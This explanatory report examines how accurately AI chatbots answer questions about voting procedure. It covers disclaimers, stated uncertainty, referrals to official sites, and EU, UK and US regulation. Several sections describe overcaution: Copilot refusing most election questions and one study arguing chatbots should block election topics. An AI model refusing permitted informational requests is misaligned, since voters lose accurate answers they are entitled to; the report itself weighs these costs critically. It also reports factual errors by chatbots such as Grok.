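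News studies are probably a better guide to answers about alleged election fraud than to answers about voting procedure. In the audit by de la Fuente and colleagues, 40% of the citations on loaded questions were to news outlets, while most of the citations on ordinary voter questions were to government websites. None of these studies measured citation recall or precision on questions about how to vote.

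## Do warnings and referrals to official sites protect voters?

General warnings that a chatbot can make mistakes probably protect voters very little. Stating uncertainty in the answer itself has worked better in experiments, but none of them used questions about how to vote. Referrals to official sites give voters a way to catch errors, but only about two in five ChatGPT answers included a referral in early 2026, and people rarely open the links in AI summaries. Refusing to answer prevents false answers but also withholds correct ones.

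### Forms of warning and referral

Developers use six main forms, often in combination.

| Form | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Standing notice | "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." | It is the same under right and wrong answers |
| Stated uncertainty | An answer that begins "I'm not sure, but" | A model can be confident and wrong |
| Knowledge-cutoff notice | The date when Claude's training data end | The voter doesn't know whether a rule has changed since |
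| Banner or link | Claude's link to TurboVote | The voter has to open it |
| List of links without prose | Google's response to many election questions in February 2026 | The voter has to pick a page and find the answer there |
| Refusal | Copilot's reply in 2024 that it couldn't respond to the topic | It blocks correct answers too |

When France called a snap election in the summer of 2024, Claude's training data ended in April and contained nothing about it. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) explains that the company then made the cutoff date more prominent by putting it in both Claude's standing instructions and its election banner. This helps when an election is new, but much less with a rule like Minnesota's witness requirement, which changed in 2024 but which models still got wrong in June 2026.

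Claude.ai shows a banner when someone asks about registration, polling places, election dates or what is on the ballot. Anthropic's *U.S. elections readiness* (2024) describes an early version, a pop-up that offered to take users to TurboVote, a voter service from Democracy Works. Some chatbots now also use Democracy Works' data in their answers. In other countries, Anthropic referred users to bodies such as the UK Electoral Commission. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use TurboVote again for the US midterms and planned a similar banner for Brazil.

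TurboVote is nonpartisan but isn't an official source. The banner is also part of Anthropic's website, so a voter who uses Claude through another company's app may never see it.

### How often answers mention the official site

States United considered referral to official sites the most important measure of usefulness to voters in its early 2026 tests. ChatGPT mentioned the state's election website in 39.4% of its answers, and Google's written summaries did so in 55.6%. The rates were much higher for the question asking for the voter's nearest polling place.

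| | ChatGPT | Google's written summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest polling place: state site mentioned | 88.2% | 100% |
| Nearest polling place: direct link to it | 82.4% | 66.7% |
| Other questions: state site mentioned | 33.6% | 50% |
| Other questions: direct link to it | 31.5% | 26.4% |

The polling-place figures are based on few answers. They are consistent with 15 of 17 answers from ChatGPT and all nine from Google. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain the wide gap between ChatGPT's results on polling places and on other questions.

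By the same calculation, about 37% of all ChatGPT's answers contained a direct link to the state site, compared with 31% of Google's summaries, although Google mentioned the site more often.

According to States United, chatbots have to refer voters to official sites for polling places because they can't name one without the voter's address. An answer about registration can look complete without a referral.

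### Google's switch to links

On or around 2 February 2026, in the middle of these tests, Google stopped showing written summaries, which had averaged about 225 words, for many election questions. It showed links instead, under the line "Here are top web results for exploring this topic." Some summaries came back on later dates and then disappeared again. In spot checks on the same days, questions on other subjects still got written summaries.

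By States United's count, the share of responses that referred voters to a state election site fell to 0%. This makes the change look worse than it was, because the lists of links had no text that could recommend a site. When the researchers searched without an account, the lists still had an average of 1.6 links to state government pages. A voter could still reach an official page but had to recognise it among about ten links, up from fewer than four in the earlier summaries. However, the voter no longer saw a summary that might be wrong.

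When the researchers asked Google's AI why the format had changed, the response was that the change would reduce hallucinations, address publishers' concerns and make AI search more "monetizable". States United reads this as acknowledging a commercial motive, but it is weak evidence because a language model doesn't normally have access to its developer's internal decisions and can produce a plausible explanation without that access.

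States United recommends that companies put a referral banner outside the generated answer, where it would remain if the format changed and wouldn't depend on the answer being right.

### Grok and the 2024 ballot deadlines

A well-known referral to an official site followed a mistake by Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X. After Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race on 21 July 2024, Grok wrongly told users that ballot deadlines had passed in nine states, including Michigan, Minnesota and Pennsylvania. This implied that Kamala Harris couldn't replace Biden on the ballot there. Screenshots spread across social media, and Grok kept repeating the claim for more than a week.

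On 5 August, the secretaries of state of Michigan, Minnesota, New Mexico, Pennsylvania and Washington sent Musk an open letter. They asked X to direct people with election questions to CanIVote.org, the voter website of the National Association of Secretaries of State. Later that month, X began showing a link to Vote.gov, a federal website, with Grok's answers about elections.

The link was a limited remedy for this error. Vote.gov mainly helps people register and find their state's election office, so it wouldn't have directly settled whether a party could still change its candidate. The link also couldn't reach people who had seen only a screenshot. A referral written into the answer is more likely to be copied along with the text than the separate banner that States United recommends, which is easy to crop out of a screenshot.

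### Do general warnings change what people do?

The referral rates come from election questions, but the experiments on how people respond to warnings mostly concern medicine, logic puzzles and general knowledge. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed this research in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* and found that general warnings, though among the easiest for an organisation to add, had the weakest and most mixed effects.

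*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* tested the wording of ChatGPT's own notice on 186 medical students. They read three cases, each of which could fit either of two diagnoses. After they chose one, they saw an argument for the other, which the researchers attributed to ChatGPT. Only some students also saw a prominent warning. According to Blanchard and colleagues' review, the warning made no difference to how readily students took the advice. But because the cases were ambiguous, a student who switched diagnoses wasn't necessarily making a mistake.

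A disclaimer did somewhat better in an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), *To Rely or Not to Rely?* The 400 participants answered logic questions from a law-school entrance test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar, both before and after seeing advice from GPT-4o that could be good or bad. The disclaimer improved their decisions about when to rely on the advice for the logic questions, but not for the jars. Overall, the warnings and other changes to the advice tended to make people ignore good advice as well as bad.

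The researchers chose questions that a search engine couldn't answer, so participants could respond to the disclaimer only by thinking harder. A voter who doubts a deadline can look it up in a minute, but the experiment can't show how many would.

Many people already know that chatbots make mistakes, so a notice repeating this gives them little new reason to check. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users, of whom 81% had noticed an inaccurate answer in the previous 30 days. In the Scottish survey by Luxton and colleagues, only 13% of respondents considered political information from AI completely or very accurate.

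A standing notice also doesn't help voters decide which answers to check. In the June audit by de la Fuente and colleagues, 12% of the English answers to ordinary voter questions were outdated or false. At that rate, a voter who followed the notice would have to check 100 answers to catch 12 errors. If software instead put a warning on three quarters of the wrong answers and a fifth of the right ones, it would flag about 27 of the 100, and checking those would catch nine of the 12 errors.

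More specific warnings look promising. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment on three kinds of task in which people got better at spotting an AI system's errors after reading about where it tended to fail. An election chatbot could display a warning that its lists of candidates are often incomplete, or that the state has recently changed its postal voting rules.

General warnings may be more useful against persuasion than against factual errors. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes studies in which a general warning helped protect participants who saw it before talking to a model that tried to change their attitudes or beliefs. A warned voter can resist an argument, but still can't tell a wrong registration deadline from a right one just by reading it.

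### Uncertainty stated in the answer

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested warnings placed inside AI answers. They gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, and most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers chose the questions so that exactly half of the AI's answers were right. For two groups, half of the answers began with an expression of uncertainty, whether or not they were right. Everyone could search the web.

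| What participants saw | Gave the same answer as the system | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Answers without stated uncertainty | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Some answers with "I'm not sure, but" or similar | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Some answers with "It's not clear, but" or similar | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person wording had a statistically significant effect. The rise in accuracy matters more than the fall in agreement. Since the system was right half the time, disagreeing with it more often at random wouldn't have made people more accurate. They must have rejected mainly wrong answers, and a further analysis by Kim and colleagues supports this conclusion.

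People couldn't have used the phrase to tell which answers were wrong, because the researchers had placed it at random. It seems to have worked by making people check the answers. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own web search for 34% of the answers in which the system expressed uncertainty and 23% of the others.

However, participants who saw "I'm not sure" were less willing to use the system, scoring 2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 for those who saw no uncertainty. A company that adds the phrase might therefore lose users. The phrase would probably also help less with election questions, because today's chatbots get far more than half of them right, so it would more often cast doubt on a correct answer.

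Labels showing a system's confidence had smaller effects in an experiment by Warren and colleagues with 5,151 Americans. Each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer, about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. On a five-point scale of perceived accuracy, answers labeled high-confidence averaged 3.77 and those labeled low-confidence averaged 3.62. Participants also rated correct answers only slightly higher than incorrect ones (3.78 versus 3.63), even though the wrong drug answer recommended five times the correct starting dose. The experiment didn't measure whether people acted on the answers.

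In separate interviews, people disagreed about what a label such as "85% confident" means. Some thought it meant the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it meant the share of the answer that was right. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. A voter who reads the label that way may be less likely to look up a deadline. Marking the doubtful words in an answer may be clearer. Some participants in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) used such marks to decide what to verify.

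Stated uncertainty also depends on a model detecting its own weak answers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that models seldom expressed uncertainty, even when they were wrong. When models were prompted to express confidence, an average of 47% of their confident answers were wrong. Those models are now old, but the problem is likely to persist for outdated voting rules, because a model that finds five web pages all giving Arizona's former deadline has little basis for expressing uncertainty.

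The same study found that people who rate answers for use in training are biased against text that expresses uncertainty. Like benchmarks that reward guessing, this bias would discourage developers from training models to express uncertainty.

### Do people open the links?

A referral protects a voter only if they follow it. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) examined the browsing records of 900 American adults for March 2025. They made 68,879 Google searches, and 18% of these produced an AI summary. People clicked a link in the summary on 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% for pages without one.

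The comparison doesn't prove that summaries caused the difference. Questions that get a summary may be easier to answer without opening a page. The searches also covered all subjects, and someone who has to register online may be more willing to follow a link than someone who wants to know an actor's age. Still, if election summaries had the same 1% rate, a thousand visits would lead to only about ten clicks on links in the summary, official or not.

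People opened links much more often in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, where they had a set task and a source list beside each answer. They clicked at least one link for roughly a third of the answers, but reported relying on their own reading of the linked sources for about two thirds. Some may have counted reading the titles as reading the sources. One participant wrote that if a link's title matched the answer, they assumed the answer was right.

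An unopened link can make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants gave both seeing sources and checking them as reasons they became more confident. They ended up agreeing with ChatGPT in nine of the 13 cases where it was wrong. The study was small, and Blanchard and colleagues report that source citations generally reduce reliance on incorrect answers. That benefit probably depends on people reading the source.

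Anthropic described its banner in 2024 and April 2026 but didn't report how many people followed the link to TurboVote. A banner with one link may get more voters to click than a row of small citations because they don't have to choose between links.

### Learning about politics with a chatbot or a search engine

Warnings would matter less if chatbots informed people as well as a web search does. Trials by the AI Security Institute suggest that they do on broad political topics. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes the first trial, with 1,147 people in the UK. Each person researched two of four political topics, using either a search engine or one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Mistral). Participants rated their agreement with true and false statements before and after the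 research. Their ratings on the two topics they hadn't researched served as a comparison.

Doing research made people better at separating true statements from false ones. The effect was 0.26 in the researchers' statistical model, and using a chatbot instead of a search engine changed it by only 0.02. Chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes on average, compared with 20 for search engine users. In a second set of trials, with 1,711 people, instructing GPT-4o to be persuasive or to support the user's existing beliefs made no clear difference.

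The evidence for "as effectively" is less firm than the title implies. The 95% interval for the chatbot difference runs from −0.09 to 0.13. The researchers had decided in advance to treat differences of up to 0.05 in either direction as negligible. The results would establish that the two methods are equivalent only if the whole interval fit inside that range, and it extends well beyond it on both sides. The best estimate is still no difference, but the results are also compatible with chatbots being about a third less effective than search or about 50% more effective.

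In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey found a similar result in two American survey experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no outside help, and about as much as people who used Google.

None of these experiments covered voting procedure or compared chatbots with and without warnings. But they suggest that a warning that drove people away from chatbots wouldn't necessarily leave them better informed about issues.

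A warning would also have to persuade people who have had good experiences with chatbots. In the Institute's survey after the 2024 UK election, 87% of those who had used chatbots for political information considered them accurate. User ratings like this are poor evidence of actual accuracy.

### The case for refusal, and what it costs

A chatbot that refuses to answer can't give a wrong deadline. Companies usually enforce refusals with separate software that detects election questions and replaces the model's answer with a fixed message. In 2024, Copilot's message directed users to Bing's search results.

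In *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025), Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues tested whether chatbots blocked questions about the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections. Gemini answered only 2% of them. ChatGPT blocked very few, and some of its answers were wrong, including a claim that no EU member state makes voting compulsory. The researchers argue that companies should block answers on critical topics such as elections unless they have other effective safeguards.

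Copilot blocked election questions much more often in some languages than in others. The researchers asked it 100 questions in ten languages, twice each. It refused 93% of the questions about the European election in English but only 23% in Greek. For the US election, the rate ranged from 96% in English to 20% in German. Languages with fewer speakers weren't always less protected, since Copilot blocked more questions in Polish than in German.

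Whether Copilot blocked a question also depended on its wording. In a test across five languages, the researchers swapped terms such as "EU election" and "US election" in otherwise identical questions. Copilot blocked 91% of the versions with American terms and 72% of those with European ones. In Dutch, the figures were 74% and 39%, so a Dutch voter was more likely to get an unfiltered answer about their own election than about an American one.

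When Stanusch and colleagues repeated some of the European questions three months later, Copilot's refusal rate had fallen from 90% to 30% in English and from 80% to 28% in Polish. The gap between the languages had narrowed, but mainly because Copilot now blocked far fewer questions in both. The researchers discovered the change by chance.

In Gardner's 2026 figures, attempts to ask about voting in Spanish failed more than twice as often as those in English. Spanish speakers were therefore more likely to get no answer, whereas Greek speakers in 2024 had been more exposed to wrong answers.

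Refusing every question would also have withheld about six fully accurate English answers for each one that was outdated or false, according to de la Fuente and colleagues' grades. That loss might be acceptable if refused voters went straight to an official page and understood it, but the BallotBot experiment showed that voters can miss the answer even with an official guide in front of them. Refused voters might also ask a less careful chatbot or give up. Stanusch and colleagues measured how often chatbots refused, but not what users did next.

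A refusal does much less harm when the chatbot has no reliable official source for its answer, because voters lose little information they could safely use. It would help more if it included the county election office's phone number rather than a page of search results.

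## What do regulators ask of AI providers?

The European Union has asked the most of AI providers. In 2024, the European Commission recommended that the largest platforms and search engines base AI answers about elections on reliable sources, quote those sources accurately and warn users about errors. The recommendations are voluntary guidance on meeting a binding legal duty, and they set no maximum error rate. ChatGPT has until January 2027 to comply with that duty. In Britain, the elections watchdog and the think tank Demos want new laws. American AI companies mostly decide for themselves what to do.

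### The Commission's recommendations

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online services and places extra duties on those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The act calls search engines of that size very large online search engines (VLOSEs), and social networks and marketplaces of that size very large online platforms.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) advise very large platforms and search engines on protecting elections. The Commission announced them in March 2024, less than three months before the European Parliament elections, and published the official version on 26 April.

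Paragraph 36 describes hallucinations as a risk to voters, alongside deliberate fakes. Paragraph 39 lists seven measures for services that people can use to create false or misleading AI content. Two of them, marking AI-made content and filtering out abusive requests, mainly target deliberate deception. The other five apply directly to the answers voters get.

| Point | What companies should do | Limits in the wording |
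|---|---|---|
| (b) | Base answers on reliable sources, such as official information from electoral authorities, and keep quotations and references true to the cited content | "Make efforts"; for sources, also "to the extent possible" |
| (c) | Warn users about possible errors and suggest that they check authoritative sources | None |
| (d) | Test systems on election topics before release, with both their own staff and outside experts, and release them in stages | None |
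| (e) | Set metrics for safety and for the accuracy of election answers, then keep monitoring | "Appropriate" metrics |
| (g) | Show the sources used for an answer, or give users another way to verify it | "Where possible" |

All of these apply only as far as they are technically feasible with current technology. Infeasibility is a weak excuse for misquoting a source, because simple software can check whether quoted words appear on a page. It is a better excuse for paraphrasing a source wrongly, since the best automatic checkers still misjudge about one statement in five. As checkers improve, companies will have to do more under the same wording.

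Under point (g), the Commission accepts giving users a way to verify an answer as an alternative to citing the sources the model used. If a model answers from its training and adds a link afterwards, the linked page isn't a source it used, but the link may still meet point (g) by letting the user verify the answer.

The European Commission suggests that companies direct users to official information through banners, pop-ups and links to electoral authorities. It notes that these authorities can also supply voting information for companies to build into their services. It recommends having protective measures in place at least one to six months before an electoral period and for at least a month after the election.

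### What legal force do they have?

The binding rule is Article 35 of the DSA. Companies must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including negative effects on elections, and then take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against those risks. Article 35 also lets the Commission publish guidelines on suitable measures.

A company can therefore ignore a recommendation without breaking the law, as long as its own measures satisfy Article 35. Following every recommendation doesn't guarantee compliance, because the Commission describes its list as incomplete and says the right measures depend on the service.

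The requirement that measures be effective could matter a great deal for warnings. A company that puts "This chatbot can make mistakes" under every answer follows part of point (c), but experiments suggest that such notices change people's behaviour very little, so the Commission could argue that the notice isn't an effective measure. The guidelines recommend that companies test their measures, for example by showing different versions to different users and comparing the results. Such a test could show whether more voters open an official link in a banner or in the answer itself.

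The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its global annual revenue. It fined X €120 million under the act in December 2025, according to Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026). But investigations typically take 18 to 24 months. An investigation opened in January 2027 would probably finish between July 2028 and January 2029, too late to help a voter who got a wrong deadline during a spring campaign.

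The Commission also offers to review companies' measures before and after an election. The review is voluntary, and the Commission's feedback isn't a finding that the company complied.

The Commission is both a political body and the enforcer of these duties, which Verfassungsblog considers a weakness. The US government has imposed visa bans on EU officials involved in technology regulation, and in February 2026 it was preparing a trade investigation. An independent regulator might resist such pressure better.

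### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

Until 2026, the extra duties applied to chatbots only when they were part of larger services. The Commission had designated Google Search and Bing as very large online search engines, so the duties covered Google's AI summaries and Copilot in Bing. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* reports the Commission's view that the act could cover large AI models built into a designated service. A Commission source contrasted ChatGPT with Grok, which is part of a social network. The guidelines invited companies without a designated service to use them as "a source of inspiration".

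ChatGPT's search features alone had more than four times as many users as the threshold. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports an average of 185.6 million monthly users of these features in the EU for the six months to 30 September 2026, up from 120.4 million a year earlier. The 185.6 million excludes people who used ChatGPT without searching.

The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine (VLOSE) on 31 August 2026 (Schumacher, 2026, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*). The Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that can reply to users and search the web. It gives OpenAI four months, until January 2027, to meet the additional duties that come with the designation, which include assessing and reducing risks to elections. The Commission can't penalise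 OpenAI for not meeting those duties before then.

It is uncertain how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. According to *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026), which draws on reporting by Politico, a request to name the candidates in a local election should fall under the act, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not.

Companies must assess the risks of a service's "related systems" as well as the service itself. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the chat function could count as a related system, which would extend the duties further. They also note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its messaging, so a designation doesn't necessarily cover everything a product does.

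Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT is a search engine even when it doesn't search the web. They reason that a model trained on much of the internet meets the same need as a search engine, by answering open questions on almost any subject. They cite an estimate that ChatGPT searches the web for 46% of queries, so if the act applied only to those queries, it would not cover more than half of ChatGPT's use.

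Their argument fits the act's purpose better than its wording. To count as a search engine under the act, a service must let people search more or less the whole web, and a model answering from its training doesn't search the web at all.

If the duties applied only to web search, they would leave out some of the answers that most need improvement. A chatbot might answer a voter's question, such as "Can I still register?", without searching, and most of the answers without citations in the audit by de la Fuente and colleagues fell short. A company could even reduce its obligations by having its chatbot search less often.

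Tobias Mast, a researcher at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research, commented on the decision three days later, before the Commission had published it in full. In Leibniz-HBI's *Stricter EU Rules for ChatGPT* (2026), he calls the classification reasonable but says some provisions don't fit chatbots perfectly. Lawmakers designed the act for services that distribute other people's content, but chatbots also generate their own. Stanusch and colleagues see the same problem in the act's definition of content moderation, which concerns material that users provide.

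According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, designation will also let vetted researchers request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks and judge whether the company's measures are adequate. Researchers could ask how often people open the official links in election answers, which outside audits can't measure.

A voter who uses a chatbot below the threshold, such as one with 10 million EU users, could get the same wrong deadline without the extra protection. But extending the duties to every chatbot would be expensive. Verfassungsblog cites estimates that compliance costs one large platform from $150 million to €260 million a year. These figures cover all of a platform's duties, not just those on elections, but a small company couldn't pay anything close to them.

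### Should chatbots answer only with links?

The nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, which studies the effects of automated systems on society, proposed a stricter rule when the Commission consulted on its draft guidelines in early 2024. It wanted chatbots to answer every request for election information as a traditional search engine would, with a list of links ranked for quality, relevance and reliability. The Commission's final guidelines instead allow answers in prose and recommend showing the sources.

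The proposal would remove the step in which a model invents or distorts facts. Llama 2 couldn't have produced its answer about "Vote by Text" in California if it had been limited to showing links to real pages. Voters might also lose little general knowledge, since people in the AI Security Institute's trials learned about as much about political topics from a search engine as from a chatbot.

A list of links can still lead a voter to a wrong answer. If an election office's 2024 page ranks above its current one, the voter may read the old deadline. When Google replaced many of its election summaries with links in February 2026, few of the links led to state government pages. Voters can also miss the answer on the right page, as the BallotBot experiment showed with an official guide. A link would help even less if the voter couldn't read the language of the official page.

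A links-only rule would also depend on software that recognises election questions. A question about a registration deadline is easy to recognise, but one about a mayor's record on housing could be about an election or just about housing. Stanusch and colleagues note that filters both block harmless information and let harmful content through. Their tests of Copilot found large differences between languages, so the rule might protect voters in one language but not in another.

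The links-only rule would also withhold many more good answers now than when AlgorithmWatch proposed it. At that time, raters had just found about half of chatbots' answers to voting questions inaccurate. By June 2026, most of the English answers in the audit by de la Fuente and colleagues were accurate and complete. In the submission that proposed the rule, AlgorithmWatch also warned against prescribing specific measures for all companies because best practice depends on context and changes quickly, and that reasoning is a good argument against the rule.

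AlgorithmWatch also asked for a stable way to put the same questions to chatbots automatically, and for data on how many people ask about particular topics in particular places. Researchers still need both to tell how well audits match what voters ask.

### Britain and the United States

The DSA doesn't apply in the UK. The Electoral Commission, the independent body that oversees elections there, wants AI companies to have new legal duties. So does Demos, which found errors in about a third of chatbots' answers during the Scottish campaign. Local Government Lawyer reports that Demos tested the chatbots on a single day, so the results can't show whether companies corrected the errors before people voted.

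Demos also polled the public and found that 47% of adults were worried about chatbots giving inaccurate information about elections and candidates, and that 49% didn't trust chatbots for election information, the same share as for social media. These figures suggest a law might be popular, but they don't show what it should require.

Parliament could have added such duties to the government's elections bill. *The Representation of the People Bill does not protect UK democracy*, by the fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes the bill's proposals for votes at 16 and for changes to voter registration, political spending and donations. Full Fact objects that the bill does little about misinformation, even though the government's July 2025 policy paper described misinformation as a threat to democracy.

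Full Fact explains in written evidence to a parliamentary committee that key amendments on online safety and media literacy failed because they fell outside the bill's scope. Their failure is therefore weak evidence about whether Parliament would support duties on AI companies.

American voters depend mainly on voluntary measures by AI companies. ChatGPT, Google and Claude use official voting data because their companies chose to, and X was free to ignore the state officials who complained in 2024 about Grok's false ballot deadlines.

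Voluntary action can be faster than enforcement. X added a link to Vote.gov within weeks of the officials' letter, while an EU investigation would probably take at least a year and a half. But companies acting voluntarily don't have to act in time or keep a measure in place. Claude's new voting information, for example, came after registration had closed in some states. A binding duty of accuracy would be harder to impose in the United States than in Europe because the First Amendment strongly protects political speech.

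### Objections to accuracy duties

A rule that favours official sources could give too much weight to an authority whose view is wrong or disputed. Election offices make mistakes. Maricopa County, for example, gave the wrong date for Election Day on its phone line. Offices may also leave a rule on their websites after a court has struck it down. In some countries the governing party influences the election authority, so the authority's assurance that a vote was fair may be unreliable.

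The guidelines allow for these cases. The European Commission gives official information as one example of a reliable source, and also recommends working with independent media and fact-checkers to help users find trustworthy news. A chatbot can treat the election office as the main source for a registration deadline while checking for a later court ruling. If an election authority's conduct is disputed, the chatbot should present the authority's account as the authority's and include what courts and independent observers found.

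Rules that require accurate answers could also restrict political speech. If a company expects a large fine for false election answers and none for refusing to answer, it has a reason to block the whole subject. The Commission tries to limit this risk by telling companies to consider how their policies affect political expression, including parody and satire. It also asks them to show that their moderation doesn't favour particular candidates or views.

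This objection is strong for political arguments. Economists may disagree about whether a party's tax plan would raise unemployment, and a company worried about fines might give voters the answer it thought regulators would prefer. The objection is much weaker for the address of a polling place. A duty limited to voting procedure would restrict very little political speech, though it wouldn't cover invented scandals about candidates.

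The lack of a numerical standard is the hardest problem to solve, because an error rate depends on the test used. A company might promise that no more than 5% of its answers about voting will contain a false or outdated statement. ChatGPT would have met that target in States United's second round, but the six models that de la Fuente and colleagues tested on harder questions would, taken together, have missed it. A regulator would have to set the questions and grading rules as well as the percentage.

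An average can also hide poor results in smaller languages. If 98% of questions are in languages with a 5% error rate and the other 2% are in a language with a 30% error rate, the overall rate is

0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 30% = 5.5%

The company could report an overall error rate of 5.5% while speakers of the smaller language got a wrong answer almost one time in three. The Commission recommends that companies have staff who know the local language and context, but it doesn't ask for separate accuracy figures for each language.

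The Commission has good reasons not to set one numerical limit for every service. Chatbots are improving quickly, so a demanding limit today could be lax in a year, and some countries' voting rules are harder to explain than others. The Commission could instead require companies to publish their test questions and results. Its guidelines already recommend that after each election companies review whether they met their own targets and publish a version of the review. But the figures the guidelines list for that review cover matters such as response times to flagged content and the reach of media literacy campaigns, not the accuracy of AI answers.
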